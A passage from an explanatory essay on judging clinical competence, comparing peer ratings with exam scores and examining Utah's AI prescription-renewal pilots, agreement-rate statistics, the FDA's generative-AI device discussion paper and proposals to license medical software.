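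These people may have been judging reputations. In some workshops they had heard each colleague speak for about a minute, whereas a residency programme observes a trainee for years. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients) through 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. It adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

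Doctors whose supervisors had rated them highly did no better than doctors with low ratings. The death rate within seven days among the highly rated doctors' patients was 2.7% higher in relative terms, with a margin of error from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Certification exam scores predicted patient deaths much better. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had a seven-day death rate 8% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since about 35 patients in every 1,000 died within seven days, this means about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations.

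The supervisors' ratings still have some value, even if they didn't predict whose patients would live. *Assessing the impact of adopting a competency-based medical education framework* points out that programmes use Milestones mainly to give trainees feedback, and that the ratings don't determine who may seek board certification, so supervisors may have little reason to distinguish adequate trainees from excellent ones. Even so, supervisors could apparently tell which trainees would be good with patients. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) matched the ratings of 1,349 doctors with 87,885 surveys from patients they saw in their first year after training. Among doctors with higher ratings for communication, 83.2% of patients gave the best possible overall rating, compared with 79.7% among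 doctors with lower ones.

### Peers who watch the work

Surgery offers the strongest evidence in favour of peer judgement. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), 20 surgeons in Michigan each supplied one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. Surgeons rated in the bottom quarter for skill had complications in 14.5% of their patients, compared with 5.2% for those in the top quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%.

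That is a far bigger difference than any exam study has found, though each quarter contained only five surgeons. It also seems to apply to a narrow range of work. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that ratings of gastric bypass videos didn't predict complications after a different weight-loss operation, the sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top group and 5.5% for the bottom one. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that a year after a gastric bypass, the top group's patients had lost no more weight than the bottom group's. So peers who watch someone do a job may learn a lot about how safely she does it, but little about how she does a different job.

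### What examinations predict

Norcini and colleagues (2014) support Gray and colleagues' result for exams. Their paper, *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 hospitalisations for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The patients were treated by 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools who had taken the clinical knowledge part of the USMLE. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, each extra point on the exam was associated with 0.2% lower mortality. A typical gap between doctors was about 20 points, which corresponds to a 4% difference in mortality.

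Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, used more recent Pennsylvania data on 150,907 patients and found a similar effect. The odds of death were 6% lower for a doctor who scored one standard deviation above average. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. Board certification had no statistically significant association with mortality after the researchers accounted for exam scores and other characteristics. Patients may therefore learn more from a doctor's exam scores than from board certification, although they will probably never see the scores.

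ABIM's continuing assessment shows the same pattern. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. This suggests that knowledgeable doctors tend to have better results, but the study can't show that the test predicts later results because it only covered patients treated in the two years before the assessment.

These findings need some caution, because many of the researchers work for the organisations that run the exams. ABIM employs Gray, and the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE, conducted Abulela and colleagues' study. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, Gray takes his results to support standardised exams over the "subjective judgments of evaluators". The studies also include only licensed doctors, so they compare doctors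 who passed comfortably with doctors who barely passed. No statistical adjustment can show how the patients of people who never passed would have fared, because those people never had patients.

Gray's contrast between exams and evaluators could mislead, since a professional exam is itself a kind of peer judgement. Specialists decide in advance what a competent colleague should know, and every candidate has to meet the same standard. General impressions of a colleague seem to be the kind of peer judgement that predicts performance badly. The first premise of the forum argument, "peers have judged them competent", covers all these kinds of judgement, but some are much better evidence than others.

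### When reviewers disagree

Doctors also judge their peers' past work when a hospital or disciplinary board asks whether a patient received proper care. R. L. Goldman (not the philosopher) reviewed studies of these judgments in *JAMA* in 1992 and concluded that doctors agreed about the quality of care only slightly more than they would by chance. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) also describes poor agreement between reviewers as a major drawback of the method. Later estimates of the method's reliability mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, where 1 would mean that differences in the ratings came entirely from differences in the care.

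*Profiling quality of care* separates the sources of disagreement between reviewers. Doctors read patients' records and rated the care from 1 (very good) to 6 (very poor). For high blood pressure, 46% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the records, 9% came from some reviewers being harsher than others, and nearly all the rest was noise. For acute problems, differences between the records accounted for only 16% of the variation and noise for 64%.

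More reviewers can help. If one reviewer's rating has reliability r, and reviewers' errors are independent, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a hospital needs 5 reviewers for high blood pressure, where r is 0.46, and 21 for acute problems, where r is 0.16. Ramsey, who collected ratings of practising doctors from their colleagues, concluded that a reliable assessment requires 11 peers. Few hospitals could staff panels of that size for routine cases.

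Averaging reviewers' ratings removes only the errors they don't share, and knowing how a case ended can bias all the reviewers in the same direction. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 real cases in which patients were harmed. Each case also had an invented version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

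Other people do this too. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but they still let outcomes affect their ratings.

Outcome bias may depend on what reviewers are asked. In a survey of American doctors about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether they thought the patient should have seen a specialist, but changing the symptoms had a large effect. The outcome seems to influence reviewers less when they judge one step than when they rate the care as a whole. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers. That is difficult in disciplinary cases, which often begin because a patient was harmed, and a doctor who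 takes a foolish risk without harming anyone may never be reviewed.

### Rating a judge without an answer key

All the studies of accuracy above needed some outcome or correct answer to compare the doctors with. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for cases where there isn't one, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which builds on an idea of the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that a good judge should give different ratings to different cases and the same rating to the same case when it comes up again. The index divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

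index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a judge's ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between her ratings of the same case.

Suppose three doctors read the files of three patients and rate how urgently each patient needs treatment, from 0 to 10. Each doctor sees each file twice, with enough other files in between that they don't remember it.

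| | Patient A (mild) | Patient B (moderate) | Patient C (severe) | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Dr Baker | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 1, 3 | 18 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Dr Clark | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Adams's average ratings for the three patients are 2, 5 and 8, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Multiplying by the two ratings per patient and dividing by 2 (the number of patients minus one) gives a discrimination of 18. Each of her six ratings is 1 away from her average for that patient, so the squares of those distances add up to 6. Dividing by 3, because three patients each had one repeat, gives an inconsistency of 2. Her index is 18 ÷ 2 = 9.

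Clark's score of 0 is fair, because he can't tell the patients apart. But Baker scores three times as high as Adams even though he ranks the patients in the wrong order, from least sick to sickest. He may be judging by how loudly patients complain, when the sickest one is too weak to complain. He would send patient C home each time he judged these patients.

Weiss and Shanteau treat discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, but not sufficient. So a low score is a good reason to doubt a judge, but a judge can score high and still be wrong. A high score is even less informative about software that always gives the same output for the same input, because it is perfectly consistent whatever it has learned.

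### Duties, sanctions and complaints

A health service might judge doctors more accurately if it replaced supervisors' overall impressions with exams, anonymous videos and counts of outcomes. But a peer body also gives patients protections that accurate measurement alone doesn't. A licensed doctor has accepted duties towards her patients, including on days when nobody is measuring her. If she neglects those duties, a board can restrict or end her practice. A patient she has harmed has somewhere to complain, and doesn't need to prove that her results are bad on average.

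These functions partly overlap with competence. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) mentions earlier research that linked performance on the licensing exams to later disciplinary action by state boards. But a doctor with excellent marks can still sleep with a patient or falsify a record, and the board handles those cases.

The forum member who wanted peers to judge AI may have wanted some of this as well. Muralidharan's mechanic is competent but won't answer for his mistakes. Anyone proposing to license AI systems like doctors would have to say who takes on the duties. They would also have to say whom a sanction would hurt, since a doctor loses her living with her licence but a program loses nothing when a hospital switches it off.

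## Utah's AI prescription pilots: agreement with doctors as the test

Since around the beginning of 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. The system has no medical licence, but doctors who work for the company read its decisions and say whether they agree. For months, these doctors have been judging the system almost as peers judge a professional, which the second premise of the forum argument said nobody could ever do. It is less clear what a patient can conclude from the doctors' agreement, partly because a system can agree with doctors by copying their mistakes.

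### The waiver and the three phases

Utah normally acts against anyone who practises medicine without a licence. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange temporary relief from a particular rule for a company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it has to do this with the agency that regulates the industry, which in this case was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

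The office, the division and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not penalise the company for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division makes a similar promise to any clinician named as the prescriber on a renewal who relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year. Either the office or the company can end it at any time.

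A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines people have collected. The AI then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The roughly 190 medicines it can renew include statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

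The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from this. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would mean far fewer.

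Doctronic must report its agreement rate with the doctors, but the contract doesn't say how high the rate has to be. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric medicines, does have a pass mark. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests (at most 4 disagreements) and more than 99% on the next 1,000 (at most 9). A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass the first test by luck about one time in eight.

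### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the division on doctors' licences. It learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and its members complained to the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, at a meeting in March 2026. Several said the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Boyd told them individual doctors couldn't keep their patients out of the pilot, because the choice was the patient's. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he was afraid that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

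On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members, all of them doctors or physician assistants, signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a refill is a medical decision, not paperwork, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has developed side effects and whether a new medicine conflicts with the old one (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that assessment, patients may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

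The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the AI asks about the things the board listed, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. KUER pointed out that the reply omitted those professionals' overall conclusions. Officials also said the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. The board did so in May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify it, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

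The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because a doctor who checks each renewal can stop a bad one. But this doesn't address the board's worry about the later phases, because phase two removes the advance checks that are the main reason phase one is safe.

The board also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. That is easier to fix than a lack of competent judges, because a competent body already existed. Boyd's office has since set up a joint working group with the board. William Hamilton, a doctor on the board, says this doesn't amount to blanket approval of AI pilots.

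The board still has less influence over Doctronic than over a doctor. At the May meeting it also supported suspending the licence of a doctor on probation who had missed reports and failed an audit of his continuing education. The board's votes are only advice in both cases, but the division can act on that advice against a doctor. It had promised not to act against Doctronic while the company kept to the contract.

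### Five months of figures

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare give the percentages, which would work out like this for 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
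| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor would have renewed without more information | 22 |
| **AI referred the patient to a doctor (28%)** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the referral (69% of these) | 193 |
| Doctor thought the referral overly cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

The 91% covers only the requests that the AI recommended renewing. Including referrals, the first doctor agreed with the AI in 848 of 1,000 cases, or about 85%. But most of the disagreements about referrals caused no harm beyond the delay, and a doctor who asks for a blood test isn't saying that the renewal would be wrong.

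The results also include a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, even if the second doctor decided at random.

We can estimate what a fairer second look would have found. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor queried 9, and the second doctor would also have queried 3 of those. Suppose the second doctors had read all 100 and been just as strict, querying 9. The other 6 queries would have been about cases the first doctor approved. Both doctors would then have approved 85 cases, only one would have approved 12, and neither would have approved 3. So the same doctors' decisions could give an agreement rate with the AI of 97% if one approval is enough, or 85% if both must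 approve.

Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since nobody should expect the AI to agree with doctors more consistently than other doctors do. The claim is plausible, because in the estimate above the two doctors would give the same verdict 88 times in 100, which is close to 91. But the published second reviews can't establish it, because they covered only the cases that the first doctor had queried.

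The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so they have an interest in the result even if they are honest. The sample was also small. If it consisted of 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the true agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 86% to 94% because of sampling error alone. The state says it has begun an independent evaluation.

### How a better system can fail

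Even a large sample with independent reviewers would leave a problem with the measure itself. Suppose every request has one right answer, either to renew or not to renew. A doctor gets 92% of requests right, an AI system gets 98% right, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- both right: 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.9016
- both wrong: 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016

So the AI and the doctor agree in 90.3% of cases. If a regulator requires 95% agreement, the AI fails, although it makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the doctor. An exact copy of the doctor would pass with 100% agreement, even though it would get 8 in every 100 requests wrong.

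Independence isn't what causes the trouble. With two possible answers, the AI and the doctor disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The AI is right 6 percentage points more often, so they must disagree in at least 6% of cases, even if the AI's few mistakes are all ones that the doctor makes too. Their agreement rate can't be higher than 94%. Here is how four systems would fare against this doctor:

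| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the doctor | Reaches 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the doctor | 92% | 100% | Yes |
| Copy that makes 5 extra mistakes per 100 | 87% | 95% | Yes |
| Better system with independent mistakes | 98% | 90.3% | No |
| Perfect system | 100% | 92% | No |

An agreement rate still limits how far the system's accuracy can be from the doctor's, because the gap can't be larger than the share of cases in which they disagree. If they agree 95% of the time and the doctor is right 92% of the time, the system must be right between 87% and 97% of the time. Testers would quickly spot a very bad system, since one that answered at random would agree with the doctor only half the time. But they can't use an agreement rate to show that a system is better than the doctor. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Politico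 that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim no agreement rate could support.

When an AI and a doctor disagree, someone has to examine the case to find out who is right. Doctronic's founders co-wrote an earlier study that did this for 500 urgent-care appointments, and the company included it in its proposal to the state. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of the mismatches, or about 34 cases that an agreement rate would have counted against it.

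The rate of agreement in the same study depends heavily on how agreement is defined. The AI's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, so in at least 18% of cases the two disagreed about the leading diagnosis but agreed about the treatment. That may be harmless when both illnesses need the same medicine. But Doctronic gave Utah's regulators the 99.2% figure as evidence for its system, even though the study wasn't about prescription renewals.

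The calculation above also assumes that the doctor decides on her own and then compares answers. In Utah she reads the AI's questions, the patient's replies and the recommendation before she gives her view. This can raise the agreement rate of a good system, because the AI may have asked about an interaction she would have forgotten, but also of a bad one, because a long and tidy set of questions may persuade her to approve a renewal she would otherwise have stopped. The state could separate these effects by having some doctors decide each case before they see the AI's answer.

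Using the doctors' verdicts to adjust the system creates a further risk. Oskowitz said Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning that doctors found some referrals overly cautious. This will help patients if the doctors were right. But if the company keeps adjusting the system until doctors stop objecting, the system will also learn to overlook whatever those doctors tend to overlook. The AI office said it welcomed the system's caution and was in no hurry to reduce it.

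### What neither the AI nor the doctor can see

Suppose Ruth, from the earlier clinic example, moves to Utah and asks Doctronic to renew her blood pressure tablets. Her kidneys have begun to fail, but she doesn't mention it. The AI renews the tablets, and the reviewing doctor, who judges the case on the information the AI gathered, approves. Both are wrong, but the case counts as a success because they agree. Smith raised the same worry at the May meeting, saying that patients may leave things out, intentionally or not.

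Her medical record would probably have shown the problem. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not her blood tests or her last doctor's notes. Utah officials considered making Doctronic obtain the full record, or see the patient by video, before the AI could renew anything (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 6 May 2026). They conceded that missing records matter most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot is for.

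They still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse why. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. Officials also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from causes linked to not taking their medicines as prescribed.

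They mainly argued that requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for people they have never met. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

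Much of the dispute is over what to compare the AI with. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, as good practice requires, while the state compares it with refills as they often happen. If the state is right about ordinary practice, stopping the pilot could leave some patients with a hurried human approval or no medicine. But officials admit that precise national figures on how carefully doctors review refills are scarce, so neither side can say how often doctors reassess patients as the board describes.

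The state's comparison also weakens its other evidence, because if doctors often approve refills without much thought, the AI's agreement with them is a poor sign that a refill is safe. The reviewers in the pilot may be more careful than a tired, busy doctor, but someone would have to check that.

Officials also said they did not insist on full records because the list of medicines already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memo, though, they propose that patients on blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These proposals seem to concede part of the board's case, as does their recommendation to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

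### Harm, and who pays for it

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where a doctor disagreed with the AI, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no strong evidence yet that the pilot was benefiting patients.

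This is mildly reassuring. But Doctronic rated only the disagreements, so Ruth's renewal would not have had a risk score. The company has to report any harm it learns of, but if Ruth went into hospital six months later, the doctors there might not know who had renewed her tablets. Phase one is also too small to rule out rare harms.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. Agreement between the AI and another group of doctors would not be enough, because showing that renewals are safe would require tracking what happens to the patients.

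Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who is also on the state's list of advisers, has a different concern. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, the contract is unclear about how far Doctronic is accountable if its AI injures someone. The contract preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. But the company's terms of service included one provision that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another that limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memo, officials proposed deleting the first provision and exempting renewals from the second.

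Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic plans to add medicines to its list once it has shown the system is safe, and its proposal promises regular updates. The contract doesn't itself require the company to return to full review after an update. So the system that eventually renews prescriptions on its own may differ from the one whose agreement rate was measured on the first 250 patients.

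### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots. In one, Expect Fitness will use AI to help physical therapists plan pelvic-floor exercises for women. In another, August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does, starting with the lower-risk medicines on a list of about 148. August AI's terms include clearer rules on liability, better links to medical records and evaluation by a third party, so the state appears to have learned from the argument over Doctronic. Neither pilot had begun when ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) appeared on 8 October.

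The third company, Nolla Health, goes further by having its AI issue first prescriptions. With a renewal, a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the medicine. Nolla's system chooses the medicine itself, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, but only from treatments that people have approved in advance. It offers only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne.

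A doctor approves each of Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the first stage would produce about four disagreements, too few to learn much from about the kinds of mistake the system makes. One advantage of acne as a test case is that patients can see whether their skin has improved.

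Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, it may also need permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

The state has also recruited outside evaluators, including Vega Health, the Coalition for Health AI and a research centre at Stanford. They will assess whether each product meets the state's standards of evidence, but the state will still decide which companies to admit, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). This would address the weakness of having a company's own doctors assess its work. To address the other weaknesses, the evaluators would need to re-examine some cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed, and to use medical records that neither had seen.

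Mark Sendak, who runs Vega Health, said the evaluators will also consider what evidence could change a decision to approve or reject a product. For a system that renews prescriptions, that evidence could be a higher rate of hospital admissions among its patients than among similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same medicines.

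## Examining an AI as a clinician is examined: the FDA paper and the licensing proposals

An exam can show that an AI system is better than the doctors who review it, because examiners settle the right answers in advance and a candidate may score higher than any doctor who takes it. Agreement with doctors can't show this. American doctors' exam scores also predict their patients' survival better than supervisors' ratings do. So perhaps AI systems could earn trust roughly as doctors do, by passing exams, working under supervision and taking further tests later.

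On 18 August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked for comments on a version of this idea in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as considering a new approach because regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but people can type anything into a chatbot, so the range may be too large to sample. People who examine doctors have the same problem, and they don't try to test every case a doctor might meet.

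The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Rules could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later.

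### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. The horizontal axis measures how independently the function acts. Functions at the low end only provide information, such as a heart disease risk score. The next level directs someone to do something, the one after that acts under a clinician's supervision, and the highest acts alone. The vertical axis measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

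*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, gives the agency's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, even though the software only gives advice. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

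The user also matters, because a patient may be less able than a doctor to spot a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive during the conversation. Telling the user to "talk to your doctor" wouldn't move a device to a safer part of the grid. A developer also couldn't avoid failures by having the device send everyone to hospital, since the FDA would count needless referrals as failures too.

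The grid ranks risks, but Covington points out that the FDA hasn't yet explained how much evidence a company would need for each part of it, or how it fits the three existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that sharp lines on the grid would lead companies to design around the lines instead of around the risk.

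### The exam and what follows it

Before release, a device would go through benchmarking and then clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running standard tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, in four groups:

| Group | What testers would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its job when users push it to do something else, and admits uncertainty |
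| Clinical proficiency | Whether it follows current guidelines, asks useful follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and explains things clearly |
| Generalizability | Whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or reword a question, and whether it works for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic skills (only for devices that carry out tasks in several steps) | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool has failed and waits for human approval before doing anything irreversible |

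The FDA would test the finished product, not only the AI model inside it. WSGR, an American law firm, explains that a device's performance also depends on its prompts, the information it retrieves, its guardrails and its interface. A company therefore couldn't get a product through FDA review just by showing that the underlying model had passed a medical exam. The model may control only part of what the product does. In a device from UpDoc, which Innolitics says the FDA cleared in December 2025, a language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

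Published test questions are a problem for AI in a way they aren't for people, because developers train models on huge amounts of text. If that text includes the test, a high score may partly reflect memory. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep some test sets secret. It would also expect any person or AI model that marks open-ended answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer.

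Clinical confirmation would check how the device does in something closer to real use. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Testers run the device on data from past patients.
2. They run it alongside real care but hide its outputs from the people giving the care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Actors trained to play patients talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge its work on real cases.
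5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. After release, a company might have to repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a change in performance as the patients, data or model change.

Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. Her more serious complaint is that the FDA hasn't discussed how a company should work out the requirements that a pass mark would depend on.

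### Better than whom?

Setting a pass mark also requires deciding what to compare the device with. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing many devices with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The FDA asks whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists.

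These standards can be far apart. Suppose five doctors each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

The panel is therefore right about 94% of the time. A device that is right 88% of the time would be more accurate than any doctor on the panel but less accurate than the panel as a whole. Real doctors make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would have a smaller advantage.

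If the panel also decides which answers are correct, the test has the same weakness as Utah's agreement rate, and no device can score higher than the panel. Testers would need another source of correct answers, such as a biopsy or the patient's later outcome.

Whether to compare an AI with generalists or specialists should probably depend on who would otherwise do the job. An app that checks moles might do better than family doctors and worse than dermatologists. Comparing it with dermatologists is unfair if its users would otherwise see a family doctor, but a hospital that wants to replace its dermatologists with the app shouldn't be satisfied that it does better than family doctors.

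WSGR reports that the FDA also asks about comparing a device with the care patients would get without it, which may be a delayed appointment or nothing at all. This comparison seems right for deciding whether patients are better off with the device, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether the device is competent, since even a mediocre device may be better than no care.

If a doctor will use the device, the FDA may judge the doctor and the device together. An accurate device can make a doctor's decisions worse if she follows its rare mistakes, and it has no effect if she ignores it.

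### A licence for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. A system would have a defined scope of practice and start under supervision. It would have to pass further tests to keep its licence, and it could face discipline. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators to copy, and the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, have written model acts on the subject.

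Whether a licence would amount to peer judgement depends on who grants it. Under the FDA's approach, independent clinicians might mark a device's answers, but the agency would decide whether the company could sell it, so the clinicians would have a peer body's expertise without its authority. A board of practising doctors that could grant and withdraw licences would have both. It would count as a peer body in the sense used here, even though none of its members is an AI system, because doctors can judge whether a prescription is right even if the prescriber's inner workings differ from their own.

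Doctors would need help with other parts of the job, though. Few of them could tell whether exam questions had leaked into a model's training data, or whether a recent update had changed how it handles children's doses. Engineers could investigate both, but they aren't qualified to judge the prescriptions. A board with both doctors and engineers would probably assess AI better than a medical board could, and it would look less like a profession judging its own members. Seats for the companies that make the systems would be harder to justify, since they have so much to gain from each licence.

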